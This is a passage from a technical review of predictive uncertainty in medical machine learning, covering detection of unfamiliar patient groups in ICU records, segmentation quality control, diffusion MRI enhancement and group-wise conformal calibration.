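They compared logistic regression, single networks, Monte Carlo dropout, a Bayesian network and three kinds of ensemble. The scores included entropy and several measures of disagreement. Two other methods, a simple density model and an autoencoder, ignored the outcome and measured only how unusual a record was. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a record and then reconstructs it, usually with larger errors for unfamiliar records.

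Newborns were the only group that the scores reliably separated from familiar patients. The density model and the autoencoder also separated the other groups poorly, though better than the classifiers did. The table shows how well a single network predicted death in some of the groups held out of MIMIC-III. The network's AUROC for ordinary test patients was 0.85, meaning that in 85% of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, it gave the higher risk to the one who died.

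| Held-out group | Size relative to the training set | Features that differ significantly | AUROC for death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned admissions | 13% | 64% | 0.88 |
| Men | 55% | 30% | 0.85 |
| Black patients | 10% | 51% | 0.85 |
| White patients | 71% | 33% | 0.83 |
| Thyroid disorders | 8% | 39% | 0.81 |
| Acute kidney failure | 20% | 57% | 0.78 |
| Emergency admissions | 87% | 59% | 0.74 |
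| Newborns | 15% | 70% | 0.34 |

For several of these groups, the missing warning did little harm. The network ranked planned admissions by risk slightly more accurately than it did ordinary test patients, even though its training data included no planned admissions.

Ulmer and colleagues use emergency admissions to show the danger. With these patients held out of training, the network predicted their deaths much less well, yet its uncertainty barely distinguished them from familiar patients. Removing them left only about 2,000 of roughly 14,800 training stays, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from the smaller training set rather than the patients' unfamiliarity.

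Another test treated all the patients in each database as unfamiliar to models trained on the other. The density model and the autoencoder detected the change best, and the records from the two sources hardly overlapped in a two-dimensional plot. But most of the networks had an AUROC of 0.87 for predicting death in the other database, slightly higher than in their own. A warning would have correctly identified patients as coming from a different database, but would have wrongly suggested that the model ranked their risks less well.

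### Why the groups were hard to find

The models received no direct information about sex, ethnicity, diagnosis or type of admission. A network trained only on men could flag a woman as unfamiliar only if her heart rate, blood pressure and other measurements looked unusual. Some of the groups may be nearly impossible to detect from these inputs, whatever score a developer uses. When Ulmer and colleagues plotted the eICU records, the planned admissions were scattered among the other patients.

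The percentage of significantly different features makes the groups look more distinct than they are. In eICU, 81% of features differed for planned admissions, compared with 70% for newborns in MIMIC-III, but the methods still failed to identify the planned admissions. With about 4,600 planned admissions and 22,000 other training stays, a difference in means of only 0.04 standard deviations is significant at the 1% level that Ulmer and colleagues used. A normally distributed feature with that difference would separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.51.

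Ulmer and colleagues also explain why classifiers can make confident predictions for records far from the training data. A classifier divides the space of possible records into regions, many of which extend indefinitely. Far from the boundary between two regions, its predictions are confident even if no training record is nearby. Averaging several classifiers widens the uncertain zone around the boundary, but predictions far from it usually remain confident.

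They tested this by multiplying one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 across the test set. For most classifiers, the detection score fell well below 0.5 as the values became more extreme, so the corrupted records looked safer than the originals.

In a hypothetical example, an ensemble's three models predict the log-odds of death as −2 + bx, where x is a measurement in standard deviations above average and b is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, depending on the model.

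| x | Predicted risks | Standard deviation of the three risks | Entropy of the average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17%, 18%, 20% | 0.012 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 88%, 95%, 98% | 0.043 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0.000 | 0.00 |

Disagreement rises at first and then disappears, because no model can predict a risk above 100%. Regression has no such ceiling, so this part of the failure does not apply to disagreement in regression. Three linear models of blood pressure with slopes of 4, 5 and 6 mmHg per standard deviation would disagree by 0.8 mmHg at x = 1 and by 82 mmHg at x = 100. A predicted σ could rise or fall, as in the blood pressure example.

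Two classifiers did comparatively well on corrupted values. One was an ensemble that keeps its members different by pulling each one's weights towards a different random point. The other was the Bayesian network, but its AUROC for predicting death was only 0.63, and Ulmer and colleagues suspect that its predictions varied because it fitted the data poorly.

A confident prediction for an impossible value can be reasonable. Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, give the example of a body temperature of 100 °C, for which a model should predict a very high risk if risk rises with temperature. They add that software could catch such values before they reach the model.

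### Emergency and planned admissions

Meijerink and colleagues had run similar tests on MIMIC-III a few months earlier. They compared a variational autoencoder, which compresses each record to a probability distribution, with an ensemble of five networks, an ensemble of logistic regressions, and Monte Carlo dropout. The autoencoder scored above 0.5 for every held-out group. The other methods scored close to 0.5 for most groups. The exceptions were emergency admissions, which they detected most clearly, and planned admissions, to which they assigned lower uncertainty than to familiar patients.

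Meijerink and colleagues note that the networks predicted deaths poorly among emergency patients and well among planned admissions. They conclude that ensembles tend to be more uncertain where they generalise badly, and they consider this probably the most important property.

The same two results could arise even if entropy did not respond to unfamiliarity. Patients admitted for planned surgery presumably have a lower risk of death, which usually means lower entropy. Suppose an emergency patient has the higher entropy in 70% of random pairs with a planned admission, whichever group the model was trained on. Holding out the emergency patients gives an AUROC of 0.70, and holding out the planned admissions gives 0.30. A score that responded mainly to unfamiliarity would exceed 0.5 in both tests. Training on both groups and comparing their scores would help separate the two explanations, because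 neither group would be unfamiliar.

A mean-variance network could produce the same pattern if outcomes are noisier among emergency patients, just as the blood pressure model gave its widest interval to the 100-year-old. Emergency patients may also not be reliably detectable, since Ulmer and colleagues later got scores near chance for them in the same database.

Meijerink and colleagues also tested selective prediction. Because few patients died, the networks' most certain predictions were for survivors, and withholding the uncertain predictions lowered the AUROC for death. Giving deaths more weight in training reversed this effect. Using the autoencoder's score to choose which predictions to withhold still lowered the AUROC slightly, probably because some of the sickest patients have very unusual records but obvious outcomes.

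### Newborns and an ethnic minority

Ruhe, Cinà and colleagues (2019) reported in *Bayesian Modelling in Practice* that uncertainty reliably identifies out-of-distribution patients. They trained a Bayesian neural network to predict death from 25 features in MIMIC-III, and held 7,821 newborns out of training. For each patient, they drew many sets of weights from the fitted distribution and measured uncertainty by how much the predicted risk varied.

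The network was about 230% more uncertain about newborns on average, even after obvious differences such as age and weight were replaced with averages from the training data. In a separate test that held out African American patients, its average uncertainty was 130% higher for that group.

Ruhe and colleagues also report a detection AUROC of 0.759 for the Bayesian network and 0.498 for an ordinary network's predicted probability, but the table doesn't name the patient group. If the group is newborns, the Bayesian network would rank the familiar patient as more unfamiliar in about a quarter of the pairs of a newborn and a familiar patient. A hospital that relied on such a score for individual decisions would miss many newborns.

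Newborns are also an easy test because a newborn's heart normally beats about twice as fast as an adult's, and its blood pressure is much lower. Replacing age and weight leaves these differences in place and creates records that combine an adult's weight with a newborn's vital signs, which no real patient has. The replacement could therefore make detection harder or easier.

Ulmer and colleagues' results agree with this assessment, since newborns were the only group their methods detected. A warning would have been justified, because the AUROC of 0.34 in the table means that, given one newborn who died and one who survived, the network more often assigned the higher risk to the survivor. But hospitals record their patients' ages, and a rule rejecting anyone under 18 would catch every newborn without an uncertainty score.

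African American patients are a harder and more relevant test, and here the two papers appear to disagree. Ulmer and colleagues held out Black patients from the same database, and none of their scores separated them well from other patients. Part of the explanation may be that Ruhe and colleagues report an average increase for this group, and a few patients can produce a large average. Suppose 90% of the held-out patients have the same uncertainties as familiar patients, while the other 10% have 14 times the familiar average. The group's average is

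0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 14 = 2.3

times the familiar average, an increase of 130%. Even if that 10% all exceed every familiar patient, the AUROC is only 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55.

Predicted risk could also contribute to the increase. Predictions between 0 and 1 with an average of p can't have a variance above p(1 − p). Ruhe and colleagues use this limit, which has no equivalent in regression, in their analysis. At an average risk of 2%, the variance can be at most 0.02, while at 13% it can reach 0.11. Predictions for a group whose predicted risks are closer to 50% can therefore disagree more, whether or not the group is unfamiliar.

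The papers may also disagree because their models differed. Ulmer and colleagues tried the same Bayesian method, but with 588 features it hardly learned to predict death, and they note that earlier work had used fewer features. They did not repeat the test with a Bayesian network that worked well, so their results don't rule out that Ruhe and colleagues' network detected something real.

### Intervals for the risk of readmission

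Meng and Li's intervals are 95% confidence intervals for the estimated risk, like the one from the brain injury calculator, although they look more like a regression model's intervals. They contain no noise term, so in principle they should respond more clearly than a prediction interval to sparsely represented patients.

Meng and Li used data from one hospital in eICU with 2,632 patients, of whom 44% were readmitted. The ten inputs include age, glucose and white blood cell count. They trained 3,000 networks, each on a random subset of 979 patients, and used the variation between the networks to estimate a standard error for each patient's risk. They did the same with random forests, which average many decision trees.

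Interval width varied between patients, and the networks gave one subset unusually wide intervals. The average width also depended heavily on the method. Both methods had an AUROC of 0.84 for readmission, but intervals averaged 0.123 wide for the networks and 0.225 for the forests. For the predicted number of readmissions, the averages were 0.124 and 0.274. Each comparison used the same hospital patients and records, so a fixed threshold such as 0.2 would flag very different numbers of patients depending on the method.

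Either method can have the narrower intervals. In one of Meng and Li's simulations of a yes-or-no outcome with 400 training cases, the networks' intervals averaged 0.39 wide and the forests' 0.35. With a stronger signal and less noise, the networks' intervals averaged 0.28 and the forests' 0.34.

As in the lung-function example, noise would hide these differences in a total variance. An average width of 0.123 corresponds to a standard error of 0.031 and a variance of about 0.001. For a patient with a 44% risk, the noise variance is 0.44 × 0.56 = 0.246, which is about 250 times as large.

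Even without the noise, the intervals can miss an error that all the networks share. In simulations with deeper networks, the estimated standard errors closely matched the actual variation. Coverage of the true risk still fell to between 82% and 89% because the predictions were biased, as in Groningen. These test cases came from the same distribution as the training cases, so the simulations don't show what would happen to the intervals of a held-out group.

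### A wide interval for a familiar patient

Lin and colleagues predicted how far diabetes would progress within a year, using ten features from a dataset of 442 patients. Unlike the mortality studies, theirs predicted a mean and a variance for each patient and split the variance into noise and model uncertainty.

To estimate model uncertainty, they created artificial outcomes with randomly initialised networks. They then trained a second set of networks to predict those outcomes from the training patients' records. If these predictions are poor for a new patient, the real model's prediction may be poor too. They estimated noise from the real model's squared errors on validation patients, after subtracting the model uncertainty.

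They describe three patients, where ± means two standard deviations. The table splits each patient's total into its parts, assuming the percentages refer to variance.

| Prediction | Share from model uncertainty | Total σ | Model uncertainty (standard deviation) | Noise (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 ± 91 | 64% | 45.5 | 36.4 | 27.3 |
| 213 ± 121 | 2% | 60.5 | 8.6 | 59.9 |
| 113 ± 48 | 77% | 24.0 | 21.1 | 11.5 |

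For the first patient, the model uncertainty variance is 0.64 × 45.5², or about 1,325, and its square root is 36.4.

The patient with a prediction of 213 has the widest interval and the least model uncertainty. By the model's estimate, this patient is the most familiar of the three, but the outcome is still hard to predict. A threshold on total width that flags only one patient would flag this one and miss the patient at 175, whose model uncertainty is more than four times as large. The patient at 113 has the narrowest interval but still has more than twice the model uncertainty of the patient at 213. If the percentages refer to standard deviations instead of variances, the three patients stay in the same order.

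For the patient at 175, Lin and colleagues suggest that the doctor rely on experience or order more tests, because the model has seen too few similar patients. For the patient at 213, they suggest using the predicted mean and discussing what else could affect the outcome, such as the patient's behaviour.

These recommendations assume that the split between model uncertainty and noise is right, and the evidence for that is limited. As the training set grew, average model uncertainty fell sharply while estimated noise stayed almost constant, as it should. But these are averages, so they don't confirm the 64% or the 2% for an individual patient.

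The imitation method also depends on the developer's choice of networks. If both the artificial outcomes and their imitations in the blood pressure example were straight lines, the imitations would match perfectly at every age, and model uncertainty would be zero even at age 20, where there are no patients. More flexible networks avoid this extreme, but their imitations can still fail in different places than the real model does.

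Lin and colleagues simulated unfamiliar patients by moving every input up or down by as much as 20% of its range, and the average total uncertainty rose. This suggests that the uncertainty estimate responds somewhat to unusual records, but we can't tell from the total whether the rise came from noise or from model uncertainty. Random changes also break the relationships between a patient's measurements, which may still hold in a real group of unfamiliar patients.

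The noise estimate was unusable by itself. Lin and colleagues had set negative noise estimates to zero, and these zeros, which occurred for some patients, made the log-likelihood negative infinity. Adding model uncertainty gave these patients intervals with nonzero width.

### Changes over time in COVID-19 records

*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* tests a population that changed over time rather than a patient group held out of training. It divides Mexican COVID-19 records into quarters and updates a neural network classifier as new data arrive. It estimates model uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of that uncertainty in the training period.

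For every combination of training and test periods, the classifier performed better on patients below the threshold. Its performance on them hardly changed as the gap between the periods grew. The flagged patients accounted for most of the errors. The paper presents this as a safety check that adds little overhead and needs no retraining.

This is evidence for selective prediction under a real change in records, which the mortality studies did not provide. Its usefulness depends on how many patients the threshold flags. For example, if a classifier is wrong about 20% of patients, any flagged group that contains most of the errors must include more than 10% of the patients.

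The result is weaker evidence that the flagged patients were unfamiliar, because dropout also tends to give high uncertainty to patients near the boundary between two classes, where errors are common even if the population has not changed. The share of patients above the threshold could help distinguish unfamiliar patients from borderline ones. A share far above 5% would suggest a change in the population, as it did with the heart images.

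## Scans from new scanners and unseen diseases: cases where predicted uncertainty helped

Most of the patient groups held out of hospital records were hard to recognise from the measurements the models received. A new scanner or a tumour usually changes the image itself, and the most favourable evidence for predicted uncertainty comes from such scans.

### Predicting the quality of a segmentation

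A segmentation network marks which parts of a scan belong to an organ or a lesion. A hospital might use the result to measure the volume of a heart chamber, and a bad outline would make that measurement wrong. In *Quality Control for Medical Image Segmentation Under Domain Shift with Heteroscedastic Regression*, Lennartz and Schultz (2026) use a second model to catch bad outlines before anyone relies on them.

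The outcome in this regression is the accuracy of the segmentation network, not a fact about the patient. A common measure of accuracy is the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × overlap / (size of the network's outline + size of an expert's outline)

Suppose an expert marks 1,000 voxels (the small cubes that make up a three-dimensional scan), the network marks 900, and 855 are in both outlines. The Dice score is 1,710/1,900, or 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match.

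New scans have no expert outline, so the second model has to predict the score. Lennartz and Schultz's version predicts both the expected accuracy μ and the uncertainty σ of that estimate. A hospital can set a threshold for each. In the invented example below, the hospital keeps a segmentation only if μ is at least 0.85 and σ is at most 0.05.

| Scan | μ | σ | Chance of a Dice score below 0.85 | Decision |
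|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.02% | Keep |
| B | 0.92 | 0.10 | 24% | Withhold, too uncertain |
| C | 0.78 | 0.02 | Almost 100% | Withhold, probably poor |
| D | 0.78 | 0.10 | 76% | Withhold for both reasons |

In earlier examples, the interval width had to flag unfamiliar patients. Here the mean can often do so, because a good model of segmentation quality should predict a low μ when the segmentation network handles an unfamiliar scan badly, whatever σ is. A model with a constant σ could therefore still reject scans C and D. The variance matters for scans like B, where the segmentation looks good but the estimate is unreliable.

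Lennartz and Schultz compared their heteroscedastic model with three alternatives on images that differed from the training data. Score agreement segments the same scan several times, with different networks or with random parts switched off, and measures how much the outlines overlap. Predictive entropy measures how uncertain the network is about each voxel. Anomaly detection measures how unusual the scan looks. The heteroscedastic model filtered out bad segmentations more reliably than score agreement, and it kept substantially more of the good ones than entropy or anomaly detection.

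The comparison with anomaly detection fits the results of the image benchmark, where filtering by density scores withheld many correct intervals. A scan can look unusual and still be easy to segment, and a score trained to predict accuracy can become insensitive to differences that don't reduce accuracy.

*Conformal Performance Range Prediction for Segmentation Output Quality Control* (2024) uses conformal calibration to predict a range for a segmentation's performance, but its guarantee would not extend to a new kind of scanner.

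### Altered scans with known answers

The heteroscedastic model can also be trained with a method designed for unfamiliar scans. Lennartz and Schultz (2026) developed the method in *Adversarial Perturbations Improve Generalization of Confidence Prediction in Medical Image Segmentation* for a quality model that predicts only one number. That model takes as input the activations in the second-to-last layer of a U-Net, a standard segmentation network, and the U-Net's weights stay fixed. The quality model is trained to predict the Dice score, calculated either from volumes, as above, or from the surfaces of the outlines.

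The method creates new training scans as follows:

1. Find the small change to the image that lowers the predicted score fastest.
2. Scale the changes so that the predicted score falls by a chosen amount on average.
3. Run the U-Net on the altered image and compare its outline with the expert's to get the actual score.
4. Add the altered image and its actual score to the quality model's training data.

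At first, the alterations hardly affected the U-Net's segmentations, although the quality model predicted bad ones. The quality model had learned the wrong causes of failure, and repeating the steps gradually corrected this. In a later example, Lennartz and Schultz show an alteration that lowers the predicted score from 0.92 to 0.70 and the actual score from 0.90 to 0.81. The quality model still overestimates the damage, but the alterations it finds now do make the segmentation worse.

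These artificial cases have outcomes, unlike the pseudo-inputs in the blood pressure example. A slightly altered heart scan shows the same heart, so the expert's outline is still valid, and the developer can calculate the U-Net's accuracy with almost no extra work.

Lennartz and Schultz tested the method on heart and prostate MRI from a range of scanners, on several of which the U-Net did substantially worse. On unfamiliar scans, the method's predicted scores were closer to the actual scores than those from ordinary training, and correlated more strongly with them. The method also improved the order in which the model would withhold segmentations. On several groups of scans, it matched or beat score agreement, which can take up to a thousand times as much computation.

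In a related study, *A Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Model for Decoupling Sources of MRI Image Quality*, Shaw, Sudre and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict the variance of a segmentation directly, with separate uncertainties for different kinds of image damage. These reflected whether an artefact was present and how severe it was. Noise variance should rise in this case, because a blurred scan contains less information about where the organ ends. Presumably the training scans included each kind of damage, since the network could not otherwise have learned to tell them apart.

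### How much the variance contributed

The earlier quality model had no variance output, so its improvement on unfamiliar scans came from the adversarial training alone. This is the better-supported part of the result because Lennartz and Schultz compared the model with the same approach without the altered scans.

The variance's contribution is harder to assess. The heteroscedastic model appears to beat score agreement more consistently than the earlier model did, but Lennartz and Schultz had meanwhile reported clearer gains from an improved design of the quality model. The new design, the adversarial training and the variance could each explain some of the difference. The abstract of the heteroscedastic study describes adversarial training that can be combined with the regression, but does not report how much each contributed to the gain.

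A developer could measure the variance's contribution by training four versions of one design, with and without the variance output and with and without altered scans. Each version would need to retain the same number of scans, because removing more scans usually makes the remaining ones better on average. In the example above, adding a limit on σ removes scan B. That limit is useful only if it removes worse segmentations than a stricter limit on μ would.

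### Sharpening diffusion scans

Diffusion MRI measures how water moves through brain tissue. Tanno, Worrall and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning for Safer Neuroimage Enhancement*, trained networks to sharpen coarse diffusion scans. They blurred and shrank detailed scans of 16 healthy young adults, and the networks learned to recover the originals. The networks predict values and variances for each voxel of the sharp image, so this is a regression with many outcomes per patient.

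One network predicts the mean and another the noise variance. To estimate model uncertainty, Tanno and colleagues used variational dropout, which treats each weight as a random draw from

N(η, αη²)

Here η is the weight's average value and α controls how much the weight varies. The networks learn both during training. At test time, the researchers ran the networks 200 times with different random draws of the weights. The total variance combines the predicted noise with the disagreement between runs, as in an ensemble.

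Choosing α during training matters. With variational dropout, which does this, model uncertainty fell as training data increased, while the noise estimate stayed about the same, as theory requires. With ordinary dropout, where the developer fixes the rate in advance, model uncertainty hardly changed with the amount of data, so it can't be measuring how much the network has left to learn.

The next table gives the root mean squared error of the sharpened scans, in units of 10⁻⁴ mm²/s. The Lifespan scans came from healthy people aged 45 to 75, while the training subjects were 22 to 36. The Lifespan scans also used a shorter protocol with larger voxels than the training scans.

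| Network | Familiar scans, inside the brain | Familiar scans, edge | Lifespan scans, inside the brain | Lifespan scans, edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean only | 6.21 | 13.61 | 8.90 | 16.39 |
| Mean and variance | 6.14 | 15.47 | 8.89 | 17.21 |
| Mean, variance and variational dropout | 6.12 | 13.59 | 8.84 | 16.26 |

Adding the variance alone raised the error at the edge of familiar brains by 14%. Tanno and colleagues attribute this to the unequal weighting of errors that Nix and Weigend had warned about. Adding variational dropout removed this increase, and the full model was slightly more accurate than the mean-only network in all four columns.

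### Finding errors in older brains

Tanno and colleagues then tested whether they could use total uncertainty to locate large errors. They used mean diffusivity, the average speed of water movement in all directions, and called a voxel risky if its error exceeded 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ mm²/s. They chose an uncertainty threshold on the training subjects and applied it unchanged to new people. The threshold flagged 96% of the risky voxels in the Lifespan scans.

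This is strong evidence that the ranking of errors can hold when age and scanning protocol change. Unlike the intervals in Groningen, the threshold also transferred without any outcomes from the new group.

The threshold also flagged many safe voxels. Suppose 175 of 1,000 voxels are risky, close to the share in the study, and the threshold flags 20% of the safe ones. It would then flag 168 risky voxels and 165 safe ones, so about half the warnings would be wrong. This may be acceptable for an image. Tanno and colleagues suggest showing the sharpened version only where uncertainty is low and the original scan elsewhere.

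The risky voxels were mostly at the outer edge of the brain and in the fluid around and inside it, which are difficult regions in familiar brains too. A fixed map that marked these regions in every patient might also have caught many of the errors, without detecting anything unusual about the Lifespan scans. The 96% is therefore stronger evidence that predicted uncertainty identifies the hard parts of a brain than that it identifies unfamiliar brains.

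Comparing whole scans would address the second question. Tanno, Worrall and Kaden (2021) note in the journal version of the study that mean diffusivity is significantly higher in older people, so the networks' inputs reflected some of the change. The error inside the brain was 44% higher on Lifespan scans than on familiar ones. A similar rise in average uncertainty would be a useful warning about the whole scan. If the average stayed the same, the uncertainty map would still show the worst voxels but understate the errors.

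### Cysts, tumours and multiple sclerosis

Tanno and colleagues compared the two kinds of uncertainty more directly in their tests on unseen diseases. They trained only on healthy brains, then mapped predicted noise and model uncertainty separately for patients with three kinds of abnormality.

| Abnormality | Predicted noise | Model uncertainty | Known error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign cyst | Low inside, higher at the boundary | High inside | Low inside |
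| Glioma (a brain tumour) | High over the tumour and the swelling around it | High over the tumour core | Not available |
| Multiple sclerosis lesions | High mainly at boundaries between tissue and fluid | High over much of the lesions | Not available |

Model uncertainty rose over all three abnormalities, while predicted noise rose clearly only over the glioma. For multiple sclerosis, a developer looking only at predicted noise would mostly have seen ordinary brain anatomy.

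The cyst is an example of an unfamiliar case that is easy to predict. Its interior is nearly uniform, so the network has little detail to recover, but healthy brains contain few regions like it. The network was accurate there and predicted little noise, but its model uncertainty was high, which correctly flagged the region as unfamiliar.

Total interval width would have hidden the higher model uncertainty in the cyst. Predicted noise made up most of the total, and Tanno and colleagues had to plot model uncertainty on a scale five times finer to make it visible. For example, if ordinary tissue had a noise standard deviation of 10 and model uncertainty of 0.5, while the cyst had 5 and 2, model uncertainty would be four times as high in the cyst. But the total standard deviation would fall from 10.0 to 5.4, so the patient's most unusual region would get one of the narrowest intervals in the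 scan.

It is less clear why predicted noise rose over the glioma, since the training data contained no tumours. Swollen tissue holds extra water, and the networks had learned that fluid is hard to predict, so they may have extended that pattern to the swollen tissue. This is probably not the full explanation, because the cyst was also full of fluid and got a low noise estimate.

The same threshold as before flagged large parts of the tumour and of the multiple sclerosis lesions. But these scans came from ordinary clinical scanners, and there was no sharper version to compare with the predictions. The maps therefore show that uncertainty was high in much of the diseased tissue, but not whether the network made larger errors there. High uncertainty and large errors don't always occur together, as the cyst shows.

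Tanno and colleagues illustrate each disease with a single patient and call for a larger quantitative test. They also note that voxel-by-voxel error may not reflect whether a sharpened image is useful to a doctor. But an earlier model from the same line of work, which used decision trees instead of neural networks, also highlighted abnormalities absent from its training data, so the result is unlikely to be peculiar to one network.

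### Synthetic CT for radiotherapy

In radiotherapy, a quick cone-beam CT scan on the treatment machine shows whether the patient's anatomy has changed since the treatment was planned. The scan's values are too distorted for reliable dose calculations, so researchers train networks to convert it into a synthetic CT with accurate tissue densities. A wrong density can lead to a wrong radiation dose, so a warning about bad voxels is valuable.

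There is little evidence that predicted uncertainty provides such a warning. *Cone-beam CT-based synthetic CT generation for adaptive radiotherapy*, a review by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists 18 representative studies. Two of them evaluate uncertainty voxel by voxel, testing whether it is associated with errors in the image or the dose. The review finds limited evidence on calibration and on whether uncertainty can identify the cases with clinically important errors.

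The first of the two, by Hémon and colleagues, used head and neck scans from 85 patients at one centre and three patients from an unseen centre. Even if an uncertainty score flagged all three unfamiliar patients, a 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would extend down to 29%. The many voxels in each scan can't replace more patients, because they share the same patient and scanner. The other study, by Quintero and colleagues, tested abdominal scans from seven patients at the same centre as the training data, so it could not test a change of hospital.

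Synthetic CT also has imperfect reference data, because the reference CT and the cone-beam scan are usually taken at different times. Between the two scans, the bladder fills, gas moves through the bowel and tumours shrink. The review warns that these differences can look like network errors. A variance fitted to them would be large near the bladder and bowel even if the synthetic image were correct. The resulting uncertainty map could correlate with the measured error but be of little use for finding where the density is wrong.

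### What the successes have in common

The changes in the segmentation and diffusion studies were visible in the scans, and a score calculated from the input can only detect changes that appear there. For example, if the experts at a new hospital include the small muscles inside a heart chamber in their outlines, while those at the training hospital left them out, every segmentation gets worse by the new hospital's standard. But no image changes, so the quality model's μ and σ stay the same.

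A visible difference from the training data does not always raise predicted variance, though. In the image benchmark, tissue images from a new institution looked different from the training images, yet high predicted variances almost disappeared. *Diffusion MRI with machine learning*, a review, cites evidence that learned methods make deceptively confident predictions on noisy test scans, whereas the predictions of classical methods become more variable as measurement noise increases. The networks may fall back on typical values when the signal is poor, as the ensemble probably did with the masked electrocardiograms.

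A separate model-uncertainty term explains the results over the cyst and the multiple sclerosis lesions better than visibility does, but it doesn't guarantee that intervals will be wide enough. The ensemble of Gaussian networks in the image benchmark included disagreement among its members in its intervals, and they still missed almost half the outcomes in the new tissue images. The term isn't always necessary either, since a single Gaussian network flagged far more of the unfamiliar heart images than of the familiar ones. Without the term, a warning depends on whether the fitted noise happens to increase in the direction of the change.

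Training on altered inputs addresses this weakness because the loss then includes some unfamiliar inputs. But the developer has to choose alterations that resemble future changes, and training on noisy images may not help the model with a tumour. The method also needs a correct outcome for each altered input.

Some clinical regressions meet that condition. In the potassium study, a developer could mask parts of the training electrocardiograms and keep the measured concentrations as targets, because masking a recording doesn't change the patient's blood. For a completely masked trace, the loss would be lowest if the network predicted the average concentration, 3.99 mmol/L, with a standard deviation of 0.50. The network would therefore learn to widen its interval as the signal disappeared, which the original networks did not do. The same approach would not have helped in Groningen, because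 Ghent had no measured concentrations for patients with healthy kidneys on the lower dose.

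## How to test the width signal before relying on it

Training on altered inputs can prepare a model only for the changes its developer thought of, so a hospital still has to test the finished model on its own patients. The test needs measured outcomes from patients whose records were not used in training or calibration.

Testers should choose the patient groups, the threshold and the acceptable results before they look at the data. If they check 20 separate groups of 50 patients, and true coverage is 90% in every group, they still have a 39% chance of finding at least one group with measured coverage of 80% or less.

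### Coverage by group and by distance

The first step is to measure coverage within groups, because an average can hide a failure. If 90% intervals cover 95% of outcomes in 900 common patients and 45% in 100 rare ones, overall coverage is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

The groups should include the kinds of patient the hospital already knows are rare, as well as groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Uncertainty Intervals from Collaborating Networks*, forecast a blood-sugar marker in diabetic patients and note that confidence in a forecast depends on how recent and complete the patient's data are. A tester could therefore also compare patients last measured a month ago with patients last measured two years ago.

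Some patients are unusual in ways that no label describes. To include them in the test, the tester can sort all patients by distance from the training data, divide the list into fifths, and report the coverage and average width in each fifth. If coverage falls with distance while width stays level, width is not a signal of unfamiliarity. Each group must be large enough to show a fall in coverage. If true coverage is 90%, the measured coverage has a standard error of 3 percentage points in a group of 100 and 6 points in a group of 25.

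### Calibrating each known group separately

If a known group has low coverage, the hospital can run conformal calibration on that group alone. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, prove that the usual guarantee then holds within each group a:

P(y ∈ interval | group = a) ≥ 1 − α

The method requires a recorded group for each patient and measured outcomes for calibration patients in every group. New patients must also be exchangeable with the calibration patients in the same group.

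For 90% intervals, each group needs at least nine calibration patients, but coverage is unstable with so few. The guarantee holds only on average over the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn. With nine patients, one sample in 20 would leave the group's true coverage below 72%. With 99 patients, one in 20 would leave it below about 85%.

Romano and colleagues tested the method on a US health survey of 15,656 people. The outcome was the logarithm of a score that counts visits to doctors and hospitals.

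| Intervals | Coverage, non-white | Coverage, white | Width, non-white | Width, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width, pooled calibration | 92.0% | 87.1% | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| Constant width, calibrated by group | 90.4% | 90.2% | 2.74 | 3.15 |
| Quantile regression, pooled calibration | 90.5% | 89.4% | 2.53 | 3.08 |
| Quantile regression, calibrated by group | 90.2% | 90.1% | 2.53 | 3.10 |

Quantile regression gave the two groups almost equal coverage without using group membership in calibration, because its interval widths already varied between people. Neither group was rare, so the example is better evidence about fairness than about unfamiliar patients.

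Pooled calibration leaves the same patients with the widest intervals, but group-wise calibration can change the order. Romano and colleagues note that if a model fits a rare group badly, that group's intervals become visibly wider. Calibrating by group can therefore make width a better flag for a rare group, but only if the hospital has identified the group and included some of its patients' outcomes in the calibration data.

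Equal coverage by group is also only one definition of fairness. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes equal coverage across groups among patients who have the same outcome, and finds that the two definitions are generally incompatible. A hospital therefore has to choose between them. For example, suppose a model's intervals contain 50% of low calcium levels and 95% of normal ones in both groups. If 20% of group A and 5% of group B have low calcium, overall coverage is 86% in group A and 93% in group B.

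### Why nobody can guarantee coverage for every patient

Patients would presumably prefer a guarantee for people exactly like them. A Gaussian model's 90% intervals have 90% coverage for every individual only if the mean, the variance and the normal shape are all correct. Conformal methods have "distribution-free" guarantees, which don't depend on these assumptions.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* why such a guarantee can't extend to each individual. If records contain continuous measurements, such as weight or blood pressure, a new patient's record almost never exactly matches one in the data. Unless we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, we can't rule out that patients with this exact record respond differently. A method that guaranteed 90% coverage for every record in every possible population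 would have to allow for that, so its intervals would be infinitely wide on average.

A weaker guarantee might be 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to use intervals with 99.5% coverage overall. Only 0.5% of patients then have an outcome outside their interval. Even if all of them belong to one subgroup with a tenth of the patients, that subgroup's miss rate is 5%. With normal errors, these intervals are 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do essentially better than this.

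They also show that restricting the subgroups avoids this problem. A hospital can ask for coverage among patients within a certain distance of one another, or in a list of groups fixed in advance. How much wider the intervals become depends on how complex the collection of groups is. Changing the target from the outcome to its average doesn't avoid the problem. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for the conditional mean and median.

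### Reweighting for a different mix of patients

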